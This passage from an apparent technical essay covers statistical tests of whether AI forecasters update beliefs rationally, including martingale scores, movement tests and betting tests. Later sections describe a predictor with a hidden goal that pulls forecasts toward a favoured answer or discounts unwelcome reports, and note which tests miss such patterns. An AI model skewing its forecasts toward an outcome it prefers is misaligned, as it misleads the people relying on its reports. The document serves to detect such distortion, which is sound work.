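Setups with steeper slopes had worse Brier scores, which gives some support to the entrenchment reading for forecasts. If reasoning only corrected underconfident answers, there would be no obvious reason for this link. The link also held when He and colleagues controlled for domain, reasoning method, model or prompt. But the analysis compares different setups, not the first and last answers to the same questions. It also ignores the sign of the slope, so overreaction would count the same as entrenchment.

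He and colleagues also measured whether reasoning moved beliefs toward the truth, and found a small tendency in that direction. This doesn't settle the matter either, because they measured the distance between the belief and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false). Any push away from 50% reduces that distance on average if the model is on the right side of 50% more often than not. A model that moved from 60% to 90% on claims that come true 60% of the time would appear to improve by this measure, although its Brier score would get worse.

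*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for entrenchment. An idealised model picks a hypothesis at the start and generates its reasoning with that hypothesis in the context. Each further word is then likely to agree with the hypothesis, so the reasoning considers alternatives less than it appears to.

Whether this produces a positive slope depends on how the model picks. Suppose it leans 70% toward "yes" and becomes certain of whichever answer it picks. If it picks "yes" 70% of the time, its average final belief is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so there is no drift, even though its final answers are far too confident. If it always picks the answer it leans toward, its belief rises from 70% to 100% every time. He and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.1, at which a model almost always chooses its likeliest next word. This could have steepened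 the slopes. But they ran Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.0, which allows much more variation, and its slopes were similar, so temperature probably isn't the main explanation.

### Noise in the first reading

Random error in the starting belief has the opposite effect and pushes the slope below zero. If the first reading is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower, and vice versa. The changes then look like overreaction or a retreat from the original view, even if the underlying belief never changed.

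Let b be the true starting belief and d the true change. Let u and v be the errors in the first and second readings, independent of each other and of everything else. If M is the true slope, the measured slope over many questions will be:

```
measured slope = covariance(b + u, d + v − u) / variance(b + u)
               = (M × variance(b) − variance(u)) / (variance(b) + variance(u))
```

The term −variance(u) appears because the same error enters the starting belief with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign. Error in the second reading makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

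Suppose true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, and the first reading has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances are 0.04 and 0.0025. A reasoner with the martingale property would show a measured slope of −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. A reasoner with a true slope of 0.10 would show a measured slope of about 0.04, so the error would make its entrenchment look less than half as large as it is.

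Akke and colleagues point out that the original score has this bias and would label a perfectly rational agent as overreacting. Their slopes remained negative after they corrected for it. Noise of this kind can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and if it was present, the true slopes were even steeper.

A tester can avoid the problem by reading the starting belief twice, in separate calls, and using one reading as the starting belief in the regression and the other to calculate the change. The errors in the two readings are independent, so the negative term disappears. Noise still pulls the measured slope toward zero, but it no longer makes the slope negative when the true slope is zero.

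### Whose beliefs did the judge record?

The judge's instructions raise a more serious doubt about the positive slopes. At each step, the judge, GPT-4o, must report its own belief as an independent observer, not the belief expressed in the reasoning. The starting belief is therefore GPT-4o's own belief before it considers any reasoning. If GPT-4o and the tested model favor the same answer because they learned from similar text, GPT-4o may become more confident when it reads an argument it would have made itself. The slope would then partly measure how GPT-4o's confidence changes when it reads reasoning it agrees with.

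The judge also received the whole chain of reasoning in a single call. Its instructions told it to base each probability only on the current and earlier steps, but it could see the conclusion while filling in the first number. Suppose it let a fraction c of the coming change leak into its starting belief. For a reasoner with the martingale property, the slope would be:

```
slope = c × (1 − c) × variance(d) / (variance(b) + c² × variance(d))
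```

If starting beliefs vary by 20 points, changes are about 10 points and the leak is one fifth, the slope is 0.16 × 0.01/0.0404, or about 0.04. This is close to the average slope for forecasting, even though the calculation assumes no entrenchment. Smaller changes at each step would produce a smaller slope. Showing the judge one step at a time would rule out this explanation.

He and colleagues give two reasons to think their finding is not an artefact. One is that positive slopes also appeared without a system prompt and with the prompt for critical thinking. The models were therefore not just obeying an instruction to be stubborn, but a fault in the judging could still explain the slopes, since the same method measured beliefs in all three conditions.

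The other reason is that different judges agreed. GPT-4o's readings had a correlation of 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's, 0.76 with GPT-4.1-mini's and 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Their correlations with the readings of two human evaluators, who each read about 20 problems, were 0.88 and 0.72. These figures show that GPT-4o's readings weren't peculiar to it, but they compare levels of belief, whereas the score depends on small changes in belief. Judges that all peeked ahead would also agree with each other.

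The agreement between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 also helps to show what kind of errors the judges made. If all their disagreement came from equal amounts of fresh noise in each reading, a correlation of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the variance was noise, and a reasoner with the martingale property would get a slope of about −0.22. The slopes were mostly positive, so most of the disagreement probably lasted from step to step. For instance, one judge might have been more optimistic than the other about a question throughout. A constant error like this cancels out of the change in belief, so it doesn't push the slope below zero.

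### What a zero slope can hide

A slope M near zero doesn't establish the martingale property. If reasoning raises every belief by ten percentage points, the change doesn't depend on the starting belief, so M is zero. The drift appears only in the intercept, a, which isn't part of the score. Even a can be zero when beliefs drift, if half the questions ask whether an event will happen and half ask whether it will not. Reasoning that favors the event then raises some answers and lowers others, and the average change is zero.

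*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes beliefs that move toward one particular answer, wherever they start, from beliefs that move toward the answer they already favour. The Martingale Score suits the second pattern better. The first pattern can give a slope of zero, as in the example of the ten-point rise, or a negative slope. If reasoning moves every belief a tenth of the way to 100%, a belief of 20% rises by 8 points and a belief of 80% rises by 2, so the slope M is −0.1. A tester who looks only at the slope might call this overreaction, but the same regression can help identify the answer the beliefs are moving toward.

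Opposite slopes can also cancel. A model might become entrenched on political questions, with a slope of 0.1, and move away from its first answers on medical ones, with a slope of −0.1. Pooling equal numbers of these questions, with similar starting beliefs, would give a slope of about zero. A curved pattern can also be missed. If equal numbers of beliefs start at 20%, 50% and 80%, and those at 50% fall by 10 points while the others rise by 5, both the slope and the average change are zero.

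A tester can find these patterns by wording every question so that "yes" means the same kind of outcome, then averaging the changes separately for each topic and each range of starting beliefs. This takes much more data. With 100 questions split evenly into five ranges, each average uses only 20 changes. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tester could distinguish drift in any one range from chance only if it exceeded about 4 points.

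## Testing over a sequence of real observations

A tester can use real news instead of evidence invented by a person or a model, so nobody has to list the reports that might arrive. Every morning until the year ends, the tester asks the same question, such as whether a certain bill will become law this year, and gives the predictor everything published so far. But each question is tested on only one course of events, and the predictor's answer should change as news arrives, so a fault usually appears only as a pattern across many changes.

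### Revisions that nobody could predict

If a predictor makes full use of what it knows, nothing it already knows should help anyone predict its next revision. Suppose a party leader endorses a bill, and over the next four days, with no further news, the predictor's credence that it will pass rises from 40% to 44%, 47%, 49% and 50%. If the predictor regularly responds to news this slowly, an observer can predict the later rises from the first one, and the predictor should have gone straight to 50%.

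The economist William Nordhaus applied this rule to economic forecasts in 1987. He took successive forecasts of a single quantity, such as growth in a given year, and checked whether past revisions predicted later ones. They often did, and upward revisions tended to follow other upward revisions, which suggests that the forecasters responded too slowly to news.

The rule has a general form:

```
average of (known quantity × next revision) = 0
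```

The known quantity can be any information the predictor had when it gave its current answer. Nordhaus used the previous revision, and the Martingale Score uses the starting belief. Setting the quantity to 1 every time gives a simple test for drift. But if the tester uses something the predictor never saw, such as a leaked vote count, a predictable revision shows only that the predictor lacked that information.

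Each choice of quantity detects some faults well and others poorly. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose 2p − 1, where p is the current credence.

### The movement test

A predictor that often changes its mind should be learning, and so becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current credence. Uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational predictor, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

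To see why, let p be today's credence and q tomorrow's. Then:

```
movement − reduction in uncertainty
    = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]
    = 2p² − 2pq − p + q
    = (2p − 1) × (p − q)
```

Today's credence determines 2p − 1, and the average of p − q is zero by the martingale property. The average of the whole expression is therefore also zero. This holds at every step, so it also holds for the total over any number of steps.

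Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. The four possible results are equally likely, so her credence in two heads starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
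| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0 = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0 = 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and always ends at zero, so the expected reduction is also 0.1875. Expected movement and expected reduction match at each toss too. After the first toss, her uncertainty is either 0.25 or zero, with an average of 0.125, so it has fallen by an average of 0.0625, which equals the movement so far. The second toss removes the remaining 0.125 on average, which equals its expected movement because it produces a movement of 0.25 half of the time and none otherwise.

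The same holds for any question that eventually gets an answer. If the tester adds the outcome to the end of the sequence as a credence of 0% or 100%, expected movement must equal the starting uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives in between. The tester doesn't need to understand the news or know what the right credence would have been at each step.

Squaring the changes is essential. If movement were the sum of the absolute changes, a rational predictor whose credence shifted in many tiny steps could reach almost any total, so no total would be suspicious.

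### Too much movement and too little

The predictor's credence has tended to drift toward 50% when movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty, and toward the nearer extreme when movement is smaller.

Overreaction produces excess movement. Suppose a predictor gives a claim 20% and receives a clue that is right 80% of the time. The clue has a 32% chance of being favourable. By Bayes's rule, the credence should rise to 50% after a favourable clue and fall to 5.9% after an unfavourable one. A predictor that counts the clue twice will go to 80% or 1.5%, and its average later credence will be 26.6%. Its expected movement is 0.138 and its expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.098, so the movement is about 40% larger than the reduction. Underweighting a clue has the opposite effect.

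Augenblick and Rabin also distinguish base-rate neglect from confirmation bias. Base-rate neglect gives a predictor's earlier view too little weight, which produces excess movement. Confirmation bias gives that view too much weight, so the predictor becomes confident without having moved enough.

A predictor can have these faults and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each day brings an independent clue that is right 75% of the time. A predictor that looks only at the latest clue will answer 75% or 25%. These answers are calibrated, since three quarters of the claims it rates at 75% come true. But over twenty clues and the final outcome, its expected movement is about 2.03, or about eight times the starting uncertainty of 0.25.

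The test gives no weight to revisions that start at 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there. It therefore misses the exaggerator's jumps from 50% to 90% or 10%, but adding the outcome to the end of the sequence exposes them.

A single sequence can be enough to show excess movement. With a starting credence of 50%, a rational predictor's expected total movement is at most 0.25, so it can't have more than a 5% chance of a total movement of 5 or more. Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.07 with a more careful argument.

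Too little movement in a single sequence doesn't show that a predictor is irrational. For example, suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next hundred days, and he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. In the half of cases where he makes no gaffe, a rational observer's credence rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is only about 0.003. In the other half, a gaffe drops the credence to zero in one large move, which brings the average movement up to the expected amount.

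Augenblick and Rabin average over many sequences to test for smaller faults. They simulated mild versions of each fault in sets of 100 sequences, with clues that were right 75% of the time. The table shows how often each of three tests detected the fault.

| Fault | Movement test | Previous revision | Plain drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Overreaction | 62% | 14% | 3% |
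| Base-rate neglect | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Confirmation bias | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

All three tests wrongly fault a rational predictor about 5% of the time, so a test that flags a faulty predictor at a rate near 5% is useless for detecting that fault. The movement test was by far the best at detecting bad updating, and the plain drift test was the only one that detected a wrong starting credence. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests would be better at detecting a drift toward one particular answer, so a tester looking for a hidden goal should not rely on the movement test alone.

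### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the movement test to three large sets of real forecasts. The ratio in the table, movement divided by the reduction in uncertainty, should be 1.

| Source of forecasts | Events | Changes in credence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters, world events | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, baseball games | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.931 |
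| Betfair, sports betting | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

Between 2011 and 2014, the forecasts of about 3,400 volunteers moved 20% too much. Excess movement was a stable trait, because among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with that in the second half.

Fangraphs is a website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Its estimates moved 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin can only guess why. For instance, if leads have become safer than they were in those past games, the algorithm would be too slow to give the leading team a high chance. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the algorithm could still be well calibrated.

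On Betfair, a market where people bet against each other, leaving out the smallest trades lowered the ratio to 1.012. Even a ratio this close to 1 can hide faults. The market overreacted early in games and underreacted late, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Random error in the recorded answers also inflates movement. If each answer has an independent error with variance s², the errors add about 2s² to the movement at each step. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that explaining the volunteers' excess movement this way would require reports near 50% to have errors with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which seems too large.

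Language models, however, can be noisy enough for this to matter. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, fifty daily answers would add 50 × 2 × 0.0025 = 0.25 to the movement, which equals the expected total for a question that starts at 50%. Averaging four separate answers each day would cut the added movement to about 0.06.

### Betting against the predictor

A tester can turn the test into a series of bets instead of calculating an average at the end. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, each priced at the predictor's probability for that event. She may never risk more than she has. If the predictor's probabilities are right, every bet is fair and her expected wealth stays at $1, so her becoming rich is evidence against the predictor.

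*Defensive forecasting* shows how strong this evidence is. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the bettor's money will ever reach C times its starting value is at most 1/C. Starting with $1, she therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, she could stop at $20 and her expected wealth would be above $1, which fair bets don't allow.

The word "ever" means the tester can look at the result each day and stop at any time. With an ordinary 5% significance test, someone who checks after each new observation and stops at the first bad result will wrongly fault a good predictor far more than 5% of the time.

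To test revisions, the bettor trades tickets from one day to the next without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a tester suspects that the predictor's credence tends to fall back after it goes above 60%. Whenever the credence is above 60%, the bettor sells one ticket for each dollar she has and buys the tickets back the next day. If the price falls by 5 cents, she gains 5%. To turn $1 into $20, she would need 62 such gains, plus enough to offset any losses. She must choose each bet before she sees the predictor's next answer. A tester who suspects several patterns can divide the starting dollar among several strategies.

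These bets don't have to guarantee a profit. In the earlier examples, a trader could guarantee one because he knew every report that might arrive and how the predictor would respond to it. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2023) shows that nobody can do so when the possible reports can't be listed in advance, as with a weather forecaster who gets data from stations around the world each night. Any sequence of forecasts, however erratic, could come from someone who conditioned perfectly on evidence the tester never saw, as long as no forecast had ruled anything out. The bettor's growing wealth shows only that this explanation is very unlikely.

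### Forecasts several days ahead

Vovk mainly studies a predictor who gives probabilities for a series of future events and revises them every day. Suppose that on Monday the predictor gives these probabilities for the next two days: rain on both days, 40%; rain on Tuesday only, 20%; rain on Wednesday only, 10%; and no rain, 30%. If it rains on Tuesday, Monday's forecast implies a 0.4/0.6 ≈ 67% chance of rain on Wednesday. It does rain on Tuesday, but that evening the predictor gives an 80% chance of rain on Wednesday.

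On Monday, a ticket that pays $1 for rain on both days costs 40 cents. On Tuesday evening it sells for 80 cents. Tuesday's rain accounts for 27 cents of the 40-cent gain, because conditioning Monday's forecast on that rain raises the ticket's value to 67 cents. The other 13 cents is the difference between that value and the new forecast.

The 13-point difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the predictor may have seen a satellite picture as well as Tuesday's rain. If the rain were its only new information, the difference would be unjustified. When other news arrives too, the differences should be unpredictable, and the bettor can profit from them only if they follow a pattern.

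A forecast of this kind soon becomes too large to write down, since it needs 127 numbers to cover rain over a week and more than a billion to cover 30 days. Vovk therefore has the forecaster look a fixed number of days ahead and limits the bettor to tickets on those days. He notes that weather apps usually give a separate chance of rain for each day, which isn't enough for this test. Most AI predictors would presumably have the same limitation unless the tester asked about combinations of days.

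A predictor that passes the betting test is safe to act on, in a limited sense. Suppose someone makes 10,000 decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next seven days, and always picks the option with the lowest expected loss according to the predictor. By Vovk's theorem, her average loss will exceed that of any other decision method that doesn't use hindsight by at most about 0.09, unless a bettor following a suitable strategy reaches $20. Vovk assumes that her decisions don't affect the events or the forecasts, which is a serious restriction for a predictor whose answers influence what people do.

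The guarantee also fails if every decision depends on the same distant event. If the event has a 40% chance, she should bet against it each time, and she has a 40% chance of being wrong every time. A thousand daily forecasts of one election are likewise much weaker evidence about a predictor than a thousand forecasts of separate events.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two predictors can give the same answer now and respond quite differently to new observations. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, the probability the predictor gives now, from its weight, the number of new observations the belief is worth.

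The coin rule from the rollout tests, (k+1)/(n+2), gives heads a 50% chance after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. If twelve of the next sixteen tosses land heads, the forecast rises to 14/20 = 70% in the first case but only to 33/58 = 57% in the second.

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models (8 billion to 397 billion parameters) evidence about a coin in two forms, as an ordered record of the tosses and as a count of heads and tails. They then added the same sixteen new tosses to each and measured how far the models' estimates moved. The form should make no difference, since a Bayesian needs only the counts.

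They calculated the weight from two slopes. One shows how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old proportion of heads, and the other how strongly it depends on the new proportion:

```
weight = number of new tosses × (slope on old proportion) / (slope on new proportion)
```

For a Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses, the slopes are 64/82 and 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 64/16 = 64. Across the nine models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the 64 tosses were given as a record, and from 9 to 151 when they were given as a summary. The table shows five of the larger models, which estimated how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and how likely heads was on the next toss.

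| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A Bayesian predictor would have 64 in every column. The largest models came no closer to this than the smallest, and the errors were not consistently in one direction, so no simple correction would work.

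For the six models they ran themselves, Li and colleagues also compared cases in which the record and the summary had led to estimates within two percentage points of each other. After the same sixteen tosses, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two estimates moved by similar amounts only in Qwen3-32B.

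These results suggest that the models keep an answer but no count of the evidence behind it, and work out the weight of that evidence again from whatever text they can reread. An experiment supports this. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or as a record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

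Li and colleagues also gave models a belief without evidence by adding a pattern to their internal activity. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the new answer persisted through a passage of irrelevant text but mostly disappeared after sixteen new tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, it lasted about as well as a belief based on real tosses. The answers the models gave before the new tosses did not show whether the belief would last.

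A model can give past observations the wrong weight and still pass a test that looks at only one revision. Suppose it has seen 64 tosses, 32 of them heads, but gives them the weight of only nine tosses. Its probability of heads will move too far after the next sixteen tosses, but as often up as down, so the average stays at 50%. If twelve of the sixteen are heads, the model will go to 66%, when all 80 tosses support only about 55%. Further tosses will then tend to pull it back down, and a test over a longer sequence can detect this predictable fall as excess movement.

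The result also strengthens the earlier warning about summaries in long conversations. Even if a predictor gives the same answer before and after its history is shortened, it may respond differently to the next piece of news.

### What observed beliefs can't refute

All of these tests check the predictor's updating and its starting probabilities together, so a failure doesn't show which is wrong. In the well example, the predictor followed Bayes's rule exactly, but its credence still drifted upward in the district where half of the wells were contaminated. Its movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.04, which looked like overreaction. In a district where only a tenth of the wells were contaminated, its credence drifted downward and its movement fell short by about 0.04, which looked like underreaction.

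*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) examines how much a tester can conclude from observed beliefs alone. In its setup, which is unrealistically favorable to the tester, a very large number of people start with identical beliefs, each receives a separate piece of evidence, and the tester sees everyone's beliefs before and after without error. But the tester doesn't know what evidence the people expected.

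Suppose they all start at 50%. Then 90% of them receive a favourable report and move to 80%, while the rest receive an unfavourable one and move to 40%. The average is now 76%, so the equality fails, yet everyone may have followed Bayes's rule. If they had expected only a quarter of the reports to be favourable, their expected later credence would have been 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. In that case, they underestimated how often reports would be favourable but updated correctly on the reports they received.

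Everybody's credence can rise without violating the martingale condition. Suppose everybody starts at 50%, then half receive a report that moves them to 70% and half receive one that moves them to 80%. Beforehand, they might have given each of those reports a 30% chance, and a 40% chance to a third report that nobody received, which would have moved them to 12.5%. Their expected later credence was then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as their starting credence.

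Molavi proves that observed beliefs can't refute Bayesian updating when there is a finite list of possible answers and the starting belief rules none of them out. For a yes-or-no claim, only a credence that started at 0% or 100% and then moved would prove a fault. The usual requirement that later credences average to the starting one follows only if people are right about how often each report occurs. If they are right only about which reports are possible, some later credences must be above the starting one and some below, unless none of them changes.

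A later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), finds that observed beliefs can refute more when the answer is a number with no upper limit, such as the cost of a disaster. On average, Bayesian updating can't make extreme values disproportionately more likely than they were under the starting belief. This result offers little help with most forecasting questions, which have a short list of possible answers.

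Augenblick and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that the starting credence matches the true frequency. Their finding therefore shows only that the volunteers either updated badly or had the wrong expectations about world events.

Wrong expectations are harder to justify when the predictor has access to a long record. After a hundred cases in which 90% of the reports were favourable, a reasonable predictor should stop expecting only 25% to be favourable. But the memoryless Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose could repeat the same wrong expectation thousands of times without breaking Bayes's rule.

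A tester can separate the two faults by also asking the predictor how likely each possible report is and how each would change its credence. Molavi's result depends on the tester not knowing what the people expected, but an AI predictor can state its expectations in advance. Suppose a predictor at 50% says that a favourable report has a 25% chance and would raise its credence to 80%, and that any other report would lower it to 40%. If favourable reports then arrive 90% of the time and its credence goes to 80% each time, it updated as it said it would, and the error is in its 25% estimate. If its credence instead goes to 95%, it did not update as it said it would, and misjudging how often favourable reports arrive cannot explain that.

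## Goal-driven patterns the tests catch

A predictor may fail to update as it said it would because it handles evidence badly or because it has a goal. Suppose training has left a bridge predictor with a preference for high later forecasts, perhaps because officials keep paying for repairs while the forecast is high. If it skews its updates to produce high forecasts, its errors will tend in one direction, and which direction depends on how it skews the updates.

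### Pull toward a target

Economists have written down rules for people who update this way. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a person who dislikes being far from a favoured belief but pays a cost for departing from Bayes's rule, so she settles on a compromise. If both costs grow with the square of the distance and the second counts four times as much, she ends up a fifth of the way from the honest answer to the favoured one. With a favoured answer of 90%, the rule is:

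```
later answer = 0.8 × honest answer + 0.2 × 0.9
```

An honest answer is the probability obtained by conditioning on the report. Suppose a favourable and an unfavourable report are equally likely, and the honest answer would be 70% after the first and 30% after the second. The predictor will instead answer 74% after the first and 42% after the second. These answers average 58%, although its credence today is 50%.

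No check on the later answers alone will catch this, because a mixture of two probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. After the favourable report, the predictor gives reopening 74% and staying closed 26% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%), which add up to 100%. If the favoured distribution covers every claim, the later answers also satisfy the rules about pairs of claims.

The rule's one conspicuous error is that the predictor still gives reopening an 18% chance when the evidence has completely ruled it out. A subtler rule in *Inertial Updating* (2023) pulls beliefs toward a favoured outcome only until the evidence excludes it, so a tester can't rely on this error to detect such a pull.

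### Recovering the target

A tester can estimate both the strength of the pull and the favoured answer with the straight line that the Martingale Score uses. Honest later answers average to the present answer, so:

```
average change = 0.8 × present answer + 0.18 − present answer
               = 0.18 − 0.2 × present answer
```

The slope is −0.2 and the intercept is 0.18. The average change is zero when the present answer is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, the favoured answer.

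Detecting the pull takes far less data than locating the target. Suppose starting credences have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and individual changes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 questions, the standard error of the slope is 0.05, a quarter of the slope's size, but the standard error of the estimated target is about 11 points. Reducing the target's standard error to 3.5 points takes 1,000 questions.

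Random error in the first reading also makes the slope negative, so it can produce a false target. If there is no pull, the line crosses zero at the average starting credence. A recovered target of 50% is therefore no evidence of a goal when the questions start at 50% on average, but a target of 90% is much harder to explain by noise. With both a pull and random error, the estimate falls between the average starting credence and the true target. In this example, an error of 5 points in the first reading would change the slope to about −0.25 and the recovered target to about 82%.

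Mixing question wordings can hide the target as well as the drift. If half the questions ask whether a bridge will reopen and half ask whether it will stay closed, the pooled line crosses zero at 50%, where noise would also make it cross.

Another test needs no regression. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) calls an updating rule "grounded" if a completely uninformative report leaves the belief unchanged. The pull isn't grounded, since a note giving the inspection office's opening hours would move the predictor from 50% to 58%. The tester knows the correct change is zero without knowing anything else about the bridge.

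Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the chance that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Neutral additions to the records didn't change its estimates, and repeated information changed them by 0.74 points on average. An eight-point pull would have been obvious compared with changes that small.

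### Discounting unwelcome reports

A predictor could accept welcome reports and discount unwelcome ones. Suppose an honest predictor at 50% would move to 80% after a welcome report or 20% after an unwelcome one, with equal chances. The biased predictor also moves to 80% after the welcome report, but it falls only to 35% after the unwelcome one, half the drop the evidence warrants. Its average later answer is 57.5%, an upward drift of 7.5 points.

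At a starting credence of 50%, this is almost the same as the pull's 8 points. The two patterns are easier to tell apart at other starting credences. The table gives the drift in percentage points when the report is a clue that is right 80% of the time.

| Starting credence | Pull toward 90% | Half of each fall ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +14.0 | +4.8 |
| 50% | +8.0 | +7.5 |
| 80% | +2.0 | +4.8 |

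Discounting bad news has the largest effect when the claim is most uncertain, because bad news would then cause the largest average fall. The effect has zero slope across these three starting points, so the Martingale Score would miss an average rise of 5.7 points. An uninformative report gives the predictor nothing to discount, so the opening-hours test would miss this pattern too.

The predictor might have a legitimate reason to discount an unwelcome report, such as distrust of the inspector. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* models this kind of discounting. But a predictor that distrusts bad reports should allow for that in advance, so its conditional answer for an unwelcome report should already be 35%, and its present answer should be 57.5%. A drift remains only if the distrust appears after the report arrives.

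A predictor could also ignore half of the unwelcome reports and accept the rest. After an unwelcome report, it would then answer 50% half of the time and 20% the other half, which again averages 35%. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found this all-or-nothing discounting in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though for reasons unrelated to any preferred conclusion. A participant drew a coloured chip from one of two urns and reported its colour, and the model had to decide how much to trust the report. The models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the participant, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy.

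When the models did assess a report, they trusted Black participants slightly more, so an audit of those cases alone would have missed the effect. A tester should therefore present each unwelcome report several times and look at the individual answers as well as their average.

### Asymmetries in existing models

People often react differently to good and bad news, and *Conservative Updating* (2021) includes this effect in a general model of how people underreact. Several studies have found asymmetric updating in language models that nobody had deliberately biased.

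In the hospital records Zeng and Zhang studied, strong signs of worsening breathing raised the model's risk estimate by 45.2 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 25.6. Some of the difference arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the model still reacted more to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle.

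These figures don't establish drift on their own, because a rise of 45.2 points and a fall of 25.6 cancel on average if the model's probability for the worsening report is 36%. A tester also needs the model's probability for each report.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that language models learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the options they chose, an optimism bias that reversed for options they hadn't chosen. The optimism appeared only when the prompt implied that the model was acting, which is mildly encouraging for a system that only predicts. But in the study's simulations, asymmetric learning appeared to be rational for those tasks, so it isn't necessarily a distortion.

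On moral questions, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a significant asymmetry in all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.4. The asymmetry appeared mainly when the view presented to the model was far from the model's own, so a tester who used only mild challenges might have missed it.

### A belief raised in small steps

A predictor could also raise its answers too slowly for any single test to detect. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models a motivated reasoner as someone who treats each real piece of evidence as if it came with an extra piece favouring the belief she wants. Suppose the extra evidence multiplies the odds by 1.04 each day. If the real news is neutral, a credence of 50% rises to 51% after one day and 69% after twenty, because the odds have grown by a factor of 1.04²⁰, or about 2.19.

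Suppose each reading has a random error of 5 points and real news moves the honest credence by about 3 points a day. If a tester compares the first day with the second on ten questions, the average change has a standard error of 2.4 points, more than twice the one-point rise. Over twenty days, the rise is 19 points and the standard error is 4.8. The longer test detects the bias more easily because the bias adds up in one direction, while the real news partly cancels out and the reading error enters only twice, at the first and last readings, however long the sequence is.

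A tester can expose the same bias with fewer questions by giving a new copy of the predictor all twenty days of news, without the original's earlier answers, and asking it once. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that a Bayesian reaches the same final belief whether she updates in stages or all at once. If the predictor adds extra evidence only when it revises an earlier answer, the new copy adds it at most once and answers about 51%, while the original answers 69%.

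In a similar comparison, Zeng and Zhang found that their model's risk estimates were 9.5 points higher on average when they gave it its previous assessment of a patient than when they gave it only the patient's current state. For a second kind of emergency treatment, the rise was 10 points. The previous assessment could carry real information about the patient's history, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault, but including it made the estimates less accurate on average in both cases.

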